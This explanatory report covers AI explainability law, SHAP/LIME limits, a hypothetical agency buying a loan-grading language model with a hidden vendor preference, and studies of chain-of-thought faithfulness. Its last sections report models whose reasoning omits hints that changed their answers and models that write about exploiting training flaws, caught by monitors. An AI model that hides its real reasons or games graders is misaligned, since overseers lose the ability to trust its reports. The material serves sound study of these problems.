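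His practical worries are harder to answer, because an authority needs people who can examine a model and must get the material before a dispute has lasted a year. In 2026 the European Union gave the Commission's AI Office detailed powers for this. It can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system or preserve data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. But the Office mainly supervises AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. A national authority would normally supervise a specialist company's CV-ranking software.

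### A trait nobody had tested for

If every document were in order, Elena would learn that software had ranked her low based on her qualifications and experience. Under the GDPR, she might also learn which changes to her CV would have raised her rank, but these would include the type of degree only if someone had thought to test a different one.

The supermarket would learn what the provider had tested, and could discover more itself. Suppose 20 of the 240 applicants had distance-learning degrees and none reached the top 30. If the type of degree made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, this would still happen about 6% of the time, so one vacancy would be weak evidence. The chance of the same result in three separate vacancies would be less than one in a thousand. The supermarket could calculate this from the CVs and rankings, without access to the model. If it then identified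 a risk to applicants' rights, it would have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. However, its instructions do not suggest comparing applicants by type of degree.

A national authority that read the technical file would find the same gap, but it could also test the system by submitting several hundred pairs of CVs that differ only in the type of degree and comparing the ranks. A public body that enforces equality law can obtain the documents through that authority and, if they do not settle the matter, ask it to organise a test. Either body would need a reason to test for distance learning rather than any of the many other details on a CV. That reason might come from a distance-learning university that noticed how few of its graduates were getting interviews.

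## Explaining a lending model after the fact

The AI Act lets the software company in Elena's case choose how to explain a ranking, and a lender whose credit model nobody can interpret has a similar choice. Post-hoc methods are common, and the best known include LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three can work by running the model on altered inputs and recording the outputs.

### What each method computes

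LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Suppose a neural network gives a 0.55 probability of approval to an applicant who earns €30,000 a year and has lived at her address for two years. LIME generates perhaps a thousand slightly altered copies of her application, such as one with an income of €30,900 and 1.8 years of residence. It runs the network on every copy, gives the most weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a linear formula to the results. The explanation consists of the formula's coefficients, which might be 0.01 for each extra €1,000 of income and 0.03 for each extra year of residence.

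The formula describes the network only near this applicant. If the network treats people who earn more than €45,000 quite differently, the copies will not show it. The user decides how far the copies may differ from the original, and a wider range can produce different coefficients. A second run with the same settings can also change the coefficients, because LIME generates the copies at random.

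SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its contributors. SHAP applies the formula to divide the difference between the applicant's result and a reference result among her features.

Consider a lending model with two yes-or-no features, high income and long residence. The reference applicant has neither, and the model gives him an approval probability of 0.5. It gives 0.6 to someone with high income alone, 0.5 to someone with long residence alone, and 0.9 to someone with both. To explain the 0.9, SHAP adds the two features in each possible order and records what each one contributes:

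- Income first: income raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.6, a gain of 0.1, and residence then raises it to 0.9, a gain of 0.3.
- Residence first: residence leaves the probability at 0.5, a gain of 0, and income then raises it to 0.9, a gain of 0.4.

The Shapley value of each feature is its average gain. Income gets (0.1 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.25 and residence gets (0.3 + 0) / 2 = 0.15. These add up to 0.4, the difference between 0.5 and 0.9.

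Real models have more features and no obvious reference applicant. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations to try, so the software usually estimates the SHAP values from a sample of combinations. To simulate a missing feature, it fills in values from a reference group of other applicants, and the choice of group affects the result. In the example, if the reference applicant had long residence and low income, SHAP would attribute the whole 0.4 to income and nothing to residence.

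Software produces a counterfactual explanation by searching for the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision. If the lender approves anyone who scores 0.7 or above, it refuses an applicant who has a high income but not a long residence, and the counterfactual is that she would have got the loan if she had also had a long residence. Someone has to define "smallest", for instance by deciding whether €5,000 more income is a bigger change than two more years at an address, and rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

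### Two models, one explanation

A second lender's model gives the same results as the first lender's for applicants with both features or neither, but different results for applicants with only one.

| Applicant has | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| High income alone | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Long residence alone | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both features | 0.90 | 0.90 |

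In the second model, income adds 0.25 and residence adds 0.15, regardless of which is added first. The Shapley values for an applicant with both features are therefore 0.25 and 0.15, the same as in the first model. These values don't show which model the lender uses, although an applicant with high income alone gets 0.75 from one and 0.6 from the other.

Most people who ask for explanations have been refused, and they too can get the same explanation from two different models. If SHAP compares an applicant who has neither a high income nor long residence with a reference applicant who has both, it gives −0.25 for income and −0.15 for residence under either model. With a cut-off of 0.7, a higher income alone would get her a loan from the second lender. The first lender would also require long residence, but she could not learn that from her letter.

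She could have told the two models apart with a counterfactual, because the smallest change sufficient to alter the decision differs between them. She could also have done it by running the model once more, on an applicant with high income alone.

The problem in this two-feature example is general. SHAP and LIME are feature-attribution methods, which give each input a number for its influence on the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied the attribution methods with two properties that SHAP has in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. First, the values must add up to the difference between the output and the reference result. Second, if a model merely sums the separate effects of its features, each feature must get the value it would get on its own.

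They asked whether someone who sees only such values can tell how the model would respond to a small change in the applicant's data, such as whether a slightly higher income would help or hurt. Any rule for reading the values has one guaranteed success rate on models where income helps and another on models where it hurts. They proved that these two rates cannot add up to more than 100%, a total that tossing a coin also reaches. The result applies to any family of models that includes functions made of straight-line pieces, which covers most neural networks.

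In a model whose only input is income, the Shapley value of income is the applicant's output minus the average output for the reference group. If her output is 0.6 and the average is 0.5, the value is +0.1, whether another €1,000 of income would raise her output to 0.62 or lower it to 0.58. A model can be built to behave in any given way near her income and still produce any Shapley value, because its outputs at incomes far from hers change the average.

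This is a worst-case result, so it may not apply to models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks on eight standard datasets, one of them on credit approval. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in output with what the attributions implied. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs similar to the applicant's, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data like a lender's, though not on images. If the model is linear, like the points scorecard in the earlier credit example, all the methods give the right answer.

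They recommend instead deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. They calculate that for ten features, and a model whose output cannot jump too sharply, about 20,000 runs would show with over 90% probability whether changing those features by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. A computer can do that quickly for most credit models. A lender can use the same method to produce the kind of counterfactual the court suggested in the Vienna case, but it cannot safely infer one from a list of Shapley values.

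### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations conflicted. One described a refused loan for which one method indicated that a bankruptcy had pushed the model towards refusal, while another indicated that it had pushed the model towards approval.

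Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets, one of which was German Credit, a common benchmark of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features each. They measured how closely pairs of explanations matched on the top features, their order and their signs. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit than on a criminal-justice dataset with seven features, and at least as strong for neural networks as for a simple statistical model. The researchers suggest that extra features and complexity give the methods more room to differ. LIME and SHAP largely agreed, however, about which regions of a photograph mattered.

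Explanations can conflict even when all the software works correctly. In the first lending model above, long residence is worth nothing if an analyst adds it to the reference applicant's file, 0.3 if she removes it from the file of someone who has both features, and 0.15 if she averages the two. Each figure correctly answers a different question, but someone has to choose which one goes in the letter. When Krishna and colleagues showed participants pairs of conflicting explanations in a separate online study, 86% of the answers amounted either to an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or to not knowing what to do.

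One response is to train models so that the explanation methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) presents a way for developers to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. This spares the lender from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods that agree can both be wrong about what the model would do with a different applicant.

Retraining a model can also change which features it relies on most. Income and monthly spending tend to rise together, so one training run may produce a model that relies on income and the next an equally accurate model that relies on spending. A faithful ranking of features would change between the two models, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features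 are correlated in this way. It also includes a template for disclosing the instability, which would at least warn readers that the order of the reasons might have been different.

### A ranking of methods against the AI Act

In April 2026 Sovrano and colleagues compared explanation methods to find which best fit the AI Act's explanation duties. They took 30 surveys covering more than 100 methods and kept the ten methods that at least ten surveys cited. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether it names only features that influenced the output, whether it names all of those features, and whether it gives similar applicants similar explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature.

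The legal expert on the team worked out which properties each provision requires. The final score gave full weight to mandatory properties and less to optional or partial ones. It also excluded methods that were the wrong kind for a provision. LIME, for instance, explains one prediction at a time, so it could not count towards the technical file, which describes the system as a whole.

SHAP scored highest for every provision, with 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the affected person's right under Article 86, 0.84 for the duties towards deployers and 0.76 for the technical file. LIME scored poorly and had the lowest rating for stability. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, received the top rating for naming only relevant features but tied with LIME for the lowest stability rating, because its answers can change from one run to the next.

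SHAP's first place is hard to reconcile with the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP was close to guessing and LIME sometimes beat it. The two studies define success differently, which partly explains the conflict. When computed exactly, SHAP consistently divides the output as its formula prescribes. Sovrano and colleagues also gave it 5 out of 5 for leaving out only irrelevant features, which looks too generous. If long residence raised the probability by 0.1 for low earners and lowered it by 0.1 for high earners, its Shapley value for a high earner with long residence would be zero, although it affected everyone's probability.

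The researchers describe their scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not change the ranking, but this check did not test the ratings, which involve most of the judgement. Their reading of Article 86 may matter more than the ranking. They think it requires an explanation to include every influential feature, but not the model's whole rationale. Under that reading, a lender could list income and residence without explaining how the model combines them, even though that is the only difference between the two models in the table.

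### When the lender would rather not be challenged

A person refused a loan may want an explanation that helps her show the decision was wrong or discriminatory, while the bank would prefer a decision that nobody can contest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that post-hoc methods cannot help her in this situation because they leave too many choices to the bank.

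The bank chooses the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and the model itself, and many combinations are defensible. For each person in the German Credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for a single model. When they generated counterfactuals for a typical applicant using one kind of model, fewer than half still worked on another kind that reached the same decision. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. Like the phone company with its scorecard, a bank can therefore choose the true statement that suits it best. Researchers have also shown that a provider can deliberately make explanations misleading.

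Bordt and colleagues go further and deny that a complicated model has a unique true reason for its output. This can be reconciled with Sheh and Monteath's claim that only one explanation matches the process behind a decision, if "process" means the model's arithmetic. That arithmetic is fixed, but there is no single correct way to divide its result among 20 features.

Having an outside examiner check the bank's explanations does not solve the problem. To find out whether an explanation fits the model, she must be able to run the model on cases of her own. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she should ignore the explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing approval rates for men and women. Even with the source code and training data, she could confirm that the bank had used its explanation method properly, but not that it had chosen the right one.

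If a regulator prescribed the method, the settings and the reference group, a bank could no longer pick the explanation it preferred for a given model, though it would still choose the model. The argument also applies more to examiners than to applicants. A refused borrower cannot run the bank's model, so even a selective explanation may be all she has to start a complaint with.

### One case in ten thousand

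An examiner who tests the model herself still has to decide which cases to look at. A credit model might work properly except for one application in 10,000, where an unusual combination of entries makes it refuse a sound borrower. If she reads the explanations for 500 applications picked at random, the probability that none of them shows the fault is 0.9999^500, or about 95%. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, she would need to read about 30,000. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, and she would still have to recognise the faulty refusal among them.

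Software could compute the explanations for every application and pick out the unusual ones, but that helps only if the fault makes an explanation look unusual. It helps more to have a good idea of which applicants are affected. If all the faulty refusals fall within a group that makes up 1% of applicants, such as people with two current addresses, one in 100 applications from that group is wrongly refused. A sample of about 300 of the group's applications would then have the same 95% chance of including at least one faulty refusal.

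### Models that people can read

The examiner's sampling problem would be much smaller if she could read the model, because she could see a rule that affects one applicant in 10,000 even if no such person had ever applied. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations making important decisions about people should use readable models, such as short lists of rules or points scorecards, instead of explaining opaque ones.

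Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model completely, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. It can also match the predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The imitation used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

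COMPAS is also her main evidence that readable models need not be less accurate. It draws on more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules was about as accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. The simpler model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

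Many researchers disagree with Rudin about accuracy in general. Krishna and colleagues, for example, say people want post-hoc explanations because complex models are often more accurate. Rudin's claim covers only data that already comes as meaningful facts, such as income or number of past loans, and credit records are mostly data of this kind. She accepts that neural networks have brought large gains in recognising images, though she thinks they too can be made partly readable. A large lender might still care about a 1% difference in accuracy, the most she found between methods when predicting failures in New York's electricity grid. She answers that being able to read the results let her team correct the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the method could.

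She concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build. They also threaten the business of companies that charge for each prediction, since a customer who has seen three rules doesn't need to pay for them again. She therefore doubts that the market will bring about a switch to readable models, and suggests two possible laws. The stricter one would ban an opaque model for certain important decisions if a readable one performs equally well. The milder one would make any organisation that introduces an opaque model report how accurate the readable alternatives are, which would force it to try some.

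A readable model helps a refused borrower only if the borrower is allowed to see it. Rudin notes that COMPAS would probably be readable if it weren't a trade secret. Even a readable scorecard would not reveal whether an input such as the neighbourhood index stands in for ethnicity.

Post-hoc methods still have a more modest use in finding faults. Bordt and colleagues recommend them for debugging, where the people who produce and read the explanation share the same goal, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as one signal among several kinds of check. Even Rudin thinks an explanation method would have been enough to reveal that a neural network for reading chest X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which was printed on images from mobile machines. A lender's engineers might similarly notice that "prepaid phone" keeps appearing near the top of the list for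 refused applicants. They could then change that one entry in a few thousand applications, run the model again and count how many decisions change.

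## A US agency buys a language model: responsible-AI rules in practice

A lender that owns its credit model can test it on altered applications at any time. US federal agencies that buy a language model often buy only access to it, so they may have to negotiate for the chance to run similar tests. The rules they follow are mostly responsible-AI duties.

In this hypothetical example, a federal agency that lends to small businesses asks for bids in November 2026 for a language model that will read each loan application, summarise the business plan and grade it from 1 to 10. Loan officers will glance at plans graded below 5 and reject most of them. The winning vendor also sells accounting software, and its model grades a plan about 0.4 points higher if the applicant uses that software instead of a rival's. Nobody intended this. The vendor trained the model partly on its own customer success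 stories and has never checked for such an effect.

### The rules in force in late 2026

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal spending and management, has issued three memoranda that apply when an agency buys a language model. They bind agencies, so a vendor's obligations come from its contract.

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It gave them until April 2026 to put its main safeguards in place. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, covers how they buy it. It applies to contracts put out to bid since 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when agencies renew or extend them.

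The third memo, M-26-04, is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). It implements a July 2025 executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. The Pentagon's October 2026 contract templates treat both the order and the memo as mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

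The lending agency is buying through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government. GSA has added its own clause for language models that handle government data, effective 19 October 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA dropped most of the "unbiased AI" wording after criticism. The clause now calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors to make their models accurate and objective. The lending agency must still comply with M-26-04.

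### What the vendor hands over

M-26-04 requires the agency to request an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report outputs that break the two principles, and a model, system or data card. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OMB notes that cards often include the risks a developer has identified, but it does not prescribe the cards' contents. This vendor can truthfully list every risk it knows about in its card and still omit the model's preference for the vendor's accounting software.

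The agency may ask for more, including the results of the vendor's bias tests and its system prompts (standing instructions to the model). OMB's example of a bias test is a set of "prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics". A tester might ask the same question about a senator from each party and compare the answers. Pairs that named accounting products would expose the vendor's preference. However, any extra request should be directly relevant to the two principles. A preference for certain accounting software is hardly ideological, so the agency would have to rely on the truth-seeking principle, which calls for objectivity.

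OMB also advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights (its parameters). The lending agency will therefore probably have only black-box access, which is enough for comparing pairs. If it buys from a reseller, it may get fewer documents, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that the clause may make a contractor responsible for a model it does not control.

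Suppose instead that the vendor knows about the preference because a product manager wrote it into the system prompt. The GSA clause gives a contractor seven days to report a material change that materially increases bias, but a preference present from the start is not a change. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a separate duty to report material violations of the clause within 72 hours. A deliberate instruction to favour one product is hard to reconcile with reasonable efforts at objectivity, so the vendor arguably has to report it. The agency could find out sooner by asking for the system prompt, but M-26-04 makes that request optional.

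The clause also requires a summary of the steps a system records when it reasons or retrieves information. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* points out that this summary does not explain the model's internal reasoning. A loan officer might see that the model opened the application, looked up the lending criteria and produced a grade, but not why the grade was 5 instead of 4.

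### What the agency must test and assess

M-25-21 imposes its strictest requirements on "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as access to credit. AI used to decide federal loan applications is presumed to be high-impact, so the agency must test the model before use, complete an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators and keep people in charge of decisions. It must also take feedback from users and the public, and offer human review and appeals where appropriate. If the agency does not follow these practices, it must stop using the model for this purpose.

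M-25-22 requires agencies to test products "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, and to include a right to continued testing in the contract. For independent evaluations, OMB tells them to use their own data, which should resemble real cases and be kept from the vendor so that the vendor can't train its model on the test. M-25-21 is less strict about tests before deployment. It lets an agency without access to the model itself either query it and observe the outputs or send evaluation data to the vendor and collect the results.

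Suppose the lending agency runs 1,000 old applications through the model and compares the grades with whether the loans were repaid. If one applicant in ten uses the vendor's software, the preference raises the average grade by 0.04 points. That would barely affect the accuracy figures, and the agency would correctly report that the model predicts repayment well.

The impact assessment has seven parts:

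- the purpose of the system and its expected benefit
- the quality of the data and the model's suitability
- possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties
- a schedule for reassessment
- costs and savings
- the findings of a reviewer inside the agency who did not work on the system's development
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The agency can complete all seven parts without mentioning accounting software. The part on civil rights covers harms such as unlawful discrimination, but people who use a rival's software are not a protected group. The reviewer must identify "any potential concerns or gaps", which could include a commercial bias, but she would find no sign of one in the documents.

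### Waivers, pilots and a narrower definition

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice for a particular system only if she finds that following it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB requires her to explain the waiver in writing, report it within 30 days and review it every year. The agency must also publish a summary, so outsiders can at least learn that it waived the practice.

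Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, but the agency must still follow the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum length or size. A six-month trial in one regional office would probably qualify, and the model could grade several hundred real applications in that time.

An agency can also decide that a use on the presumed list is not high-impact. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets policy for federal hiring, encouraged this in August 2026. ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring* reports that the office generally does not consider résumé screening high-impact if the deciding official independently reviews the underlying record. The European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, would still treat the kind of software that ranked Elena as high-risk even with human involvement.

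The lending agency might make the same argument if its officers read every plan. But they only glance at the low-graded ones, so the argument should fail. Even an officer who reads the whole plan may find it hard to judge independently with a grade of 4 printed at the top.

### What the NIST framework and an ISO certificate add

Rules of this kind often draw on two voluntary frameworks. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's context and what could go wrong, "measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about them. The GSA clause uses the framework's descriptions of design, development, deployment and monitoring work to identify which subcontractors the clause covers. The OMB memos do not cite the framework.

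For the loan model, someone would list "may favour the vendor's products" as a risk under "map". Testers would compare pairs of applications under "measure", and the agency would require a correction or drop the product under "manage". The later steps depend heavily on that first entry, because "measure" starts from the risks already listed. The framework also calls for organisations to document risks that they cannot or will not measure, but they can document only risks they have thought of.

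ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for a company's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. A company must assess risks and impacts, keep records, audit itself and correct problems. The company also defines which parts of its business the system covers. An independent certification body can then examine the documents, interview staff and issue a certificate, usually valid for three years with annual checks.

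Such a certificate certifies that the company's management system met the standard within the stated scope. The auditors need not test the company's models themselves, and the certificate doesn't establish that any model is accurate or free of hidden preferences. In the invented case, it might cover the team that built the model but not the marketing department that wrote the customer success stories.

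An agency can still have a certificate on file as evidence of diligence. The GSA clause requires contractors to vet subcontractors that handle government data, and according to Legal 500, contractors may document this vetting with existing audit or certification materials. The vetting concerns a subcontractor's ability to handle that data, so such a certificate provides little information about how a model grades business plans.

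### Finding the preference

The preference could come to light at almost any stage of the purchase, but only if someone did more than the file requires.

| Stage | What a complete file could contain | What would reveal the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A list of risks drawn up by officials from several fields | A competition specialist asks whether the model favours its maker |
| Vendor documents | Use policy, system card, user guides, contact for feedback | The agency asks for tests that compare products |
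| Testing | Accuracy on past applications | Testers swap the names of accounting products |
| Impact assessment | Seven completed parts and a signature | The reviewer asks what else the vendor sells |
| Monitoring | Regular accuracy figures | An analyst breaks down grades by accounting product, then tests the difference |
| Appeals and feedback | Individual complaints and replies | An officer notices that summaries keep praising the same software |

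For the test, the agency takes 200 past applications and makes two copies of each that differ only in whether they name the vendor's software or a rival's. The model grades all 400 copies, and the agency calculates the difference between the two grades in each pair.

A language model may grade the same text differently on different runs, so a single pair is weak evidence. Suppose the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Over 200 pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 1.5/√200, or about 0.11 points, so an average gap of 0.4 is nearly four standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. With only 20 pairs, the standard error is about 0.34, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

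The testers would also need to try several rivals, including the market leader, in case the model simply favours well-known brands. They should use the same version and settings as the loan officers, because a reseller's instructions can change the results. Real applications with one product name changed contain few signs of a test. Testers need more elaborate audits if a model may be pursuing a hidden objective.

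The agency has the right to do all this because the GSA clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". None of the rules specifically requires the agency to check whether the model favors the vendor's products.

### Records, responsibility and paperwork

Process duties give an agency records and named officials to turn to if it later suspects a problem. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law-journal article, calls such memos "intermediate instruments" that convert broad principles into structures and procedures. If a rejected borrower complained about the loan model in 2028, the agency would already have test data, a contractual right to run more tests and the name of the official who accepted the risk.

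Some of these structures have lasted. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* reports that at least 57 federal agencies had appointed chief AI officers by July 2024. The Trump administration's memo kept the post, along with governance boards and inventories of AI uses. This is good evidence that procedural rules lead agencies to put a named person in charge, but it does not show that these officers have found any faults.

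Critics say the rules make it too easy to comply on paper. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, objects that M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and subjects existing contracts to little scrutiny. The memo's text supports both objections, since the bias tests it mentions are the vendor's own and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". M-25-22 partly addresses the first objection by requiring agencies to test products, though with a similar qualification. But an agency could test diligently under both memos and still measure only accuracy and political bias.

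The burden of the rules may also lead agencies to apply them less often. According to ExecutiveGov, Adam Starr, the personnel office's chief information officer, complained that agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. That suggests they were being cautious instead of looking for exemptions. His office responded by explaining when agencies could skip the minimum practices.

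OMB could close this gap by requiring a product-swap test whenever a vendor sells anything that its model might recommend or assess. M-25-22 already mentions "self-preferencing", but applies the term to vendors that favour their own products in pricing or in access for other businesses. Extending it to model outputs would give testers a reason to check for such favouritism there. They might still miss a preference for business plans that applicants wrote with the vendor's chatbot, because changing the name of the accounting software would not reveal it.

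## A language model's own account of its reasoning

The federal agency in the last example could have its loan model write out its reasoning before it grades a business plan. Reasoning models, which now include most leading language models, already do this on hard questions. Their developers train them to write this text, called a chain of thought, because it improves the results. A rejected borrower might well ask to see it. Unlike a SHAP value, the chain of thought is part of the process that produces the answer. If it recorded that process accurately, a company might meet a duty to explain by handing it over.

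### Planting a reason

Nobody can look up the true reason for a neural network's answer and compare it with the written reasoning, so researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplied a reason themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning of two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, mentioned them. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young applied the method to 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public.

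Each model first answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with four options per question. It then answered every question six more times, each time with a different hint. All six hints pointed to the same wrong option, which Young had picked at random:

- a Stanford professor believes it is the answer
- the model chose it in an earlier conversation
- it comes first in the list of options
- a tag attached to the question labels it as correct
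- the automatic grader expects it
- someone has found it in the answer key without permission.

Young counted a hint as changing an answer only if the model switched to the hinted option. The hint was the only deliberate difference between the two runs, and he used the settings that make a model's output least random. Because the hinted option was a wrong answer chosen at random, a switch to it is good evidence that the hint caused the change. Some switches may still have been accidental, because he ran each version only once. The weakest hint, putting the option first, produced 186 switches in 5,976 attempts, so chance probably explains switches in no more than about 3% of attempts.

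The faithfulness rate is the share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The calculation below uses ten invented answers.

| Question | Answer without hint | Hinted option | Answer with hint | Hint in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | C | Gives it as the reason |
| 2 | B | D | D | Absent |
| 3 | B | A | B | Mentioned and rejected |
| 4 | C | B | B | Absent |
| 5 | D | A | D | Absent |
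| 6 | A | B | B | Mentioned in passing |
| 7 | C | D | A | Absent |
| 8 | D | D | D | Absent |
| 9 | B | C | C | Gives it as the reason |
| 10 | A | D | A | Absent |

Only questions 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 count. In question 7 the model switched to an option other than the hinted one, and in question 8 it had already chosen the hinted one. The reasoning gives the hint as the reason in two of the five switches, so the rate is 40%. If a passing mention is enough, question 6 also counts and the rate rises to 60%.

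### Results by model and by hint

Young reports that in the Anthropic experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Young himself found mostly higher rates, using another model (Claude Sonnet 4) to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Model | Faithfulness rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% |
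| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% |

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 39% in one experiment and 74.8% in the other. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have been updated. A rate from either experiment therefore describes one version of a model under one set of conditions, and can't replace measuring a later Claude or GPT model.

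Young scored the same answers with a second method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The table compares the two methods for the five hints that added text to the question.

| Hint | Switches | Claude judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tag on the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
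| Automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ by 43 points for the professor's opinion. Much of that gap probably comes from the problem in question 6, since a keyword search accepts any mention of a professor. The low rate for the model's earlier answer may also be partly an artefact. If 186 of those 650 switches were accidental, and the reasoning behind them rightly omitted the hint, the rate for the rest would be about 50%.

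Even so, by the Claude judge's classifications, the reasoning mentioned rule-breaking hints more often than social ones. Young suspects that safety training makes models more likely to flag ethical violations. This pattern would help an investigator looking for fraud more than a borrower whose grade depended on something ordinary, such as the brand of her accounting software.

### When the reasoning omits the hint

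Reasoning that never mentions a hint may still accurately record the steps that led to the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that the hint test treats any omission as unfaithful. A professor's opinion that the answer is C, for example, might lead a model to look harder for evidence supporting C, and the evidence it writes down might then determine its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness.

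*Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to investigate such cases by stopping the reasoning at different points and having the model continue from each one many times. If the share of continuations that end in C jumps after a particular sentence, the hint probably acted there. If the share rises a little with every sentence, the hint worked as a slight bias throughout.

The objection is a good reason not to call the reasoning false, but it doesn't help the borrower much. Suppose the loan model reads the name of its maker's software, then writes four sensible paragraphs about cash flow that are a little more favorable because of it. Each paragraph contributes to the grade, but none mentions the name's influence, which is the one fact she could use in a complaint. Under the Vienna judgment, an explanation has to cover the procedure the company actually applied.

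### Why written reasoning is still useful

A supervisor can catch misconduct without a complete account. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies, universities and institutes, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that reading chains of thought lets developers catch some misbehaviour they would otherwise miss. Models that exploit a flaw in their training tasks or manipulate data often write that they are doing so, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack".

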